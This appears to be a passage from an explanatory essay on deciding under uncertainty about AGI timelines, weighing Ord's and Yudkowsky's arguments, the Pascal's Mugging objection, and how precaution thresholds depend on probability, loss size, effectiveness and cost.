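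This range also matters for people who expect AI to transform the world soon. Ord wants them to hedge against early arrival, but a plan that only makes sense if the transformation happens in three years would be wasted in most of the cases he considers possible. Someone who wants to help therefore has to choose between work that helps immediately and building skills and organisations that could achieve more later. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* includes among the mistakes treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual and choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good.

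Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. They imagine that everyone agreed AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and agreed on the right response. If acting would then feel much easier, something other than the date is holding them back, perhaps a fear of looking foolish, like that of the students in the smoke-filled room. The test helps separate doubt about the forecast from fear of standing alone, but it can't show that acting is right, since people can also agree on a bad policy.

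### Would this justify preparing for anything?

The AI researcher who answered Yudkowsky's essay thought this kind of reasoning could go badly wrong. She wrote that secret research could always, technically, be far ahead of what the public can see, and that "you can get Pascal's Mugged that way". In the puzzle she was referring to, an unarmed mugger promises an unimaginably large reward in return for your wallet. However unlikely the promise is, the mugger can make the reward large enough to outweigh your doubt. Similarly, if a big enough disaster always justifies precautions, anyone who can describe one could demand money.

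Part of the reply is that the chance of a disaster needs some support besides the disaster's size. Davidson's method would give alchemy, the attempt to turn lead into gold, a very low chance of success in the next few decades. People began trying it much earlier than AGI, a reasonable person would start out thinking it more likely to be impossible, and hardly anyone works on it now. AGI gets a higher figure because a large and well-funded field is trying to build it and most relevant experts think it is possible in principle.

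The case for preparing also depends on how much preparation would help. If it would prevent only a tenth of the loss of 50, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%, and even the 7.7% in Yudkowsky's column is too low. People who want to prepare for AGI therefore have to explain what their work would achieve if AGI came early. Otherwise they are in the same position as the mugger's victim, who has no good reason to think that paying will bring the reward. Even a probability above the threshold shows only that preparing is better than doing nothing. The same money might do more good against another danger, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

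The reply works when the chance is a few per cent but fails when it is minute. If someone puts the loss at 50 million units, the threshold is 1 in 50 million, and nobody could use a reference class or a record of past forecasts to determine whether the true chance is above or below that. The size of the claimed loss would then determine the decision, which is what the mugger relies on. Ord can avoid this problem because he thinks the chance of early arrival is substantial. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that some dangers are too improbable to be worth thinking about.

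The threshold also rises with the cost of the precaution. Suppose preparation would entirely prevent a loss of 50. A 7.7% chance of that loss easily justifies a research programme that costs 1, but a measure that costs 20, as halting a large and useful industry might, is justified only if the chance is above 40%. Anyone who wants that measure has to show either that AGI is much more likely to come soon or that the loss would be much greater.
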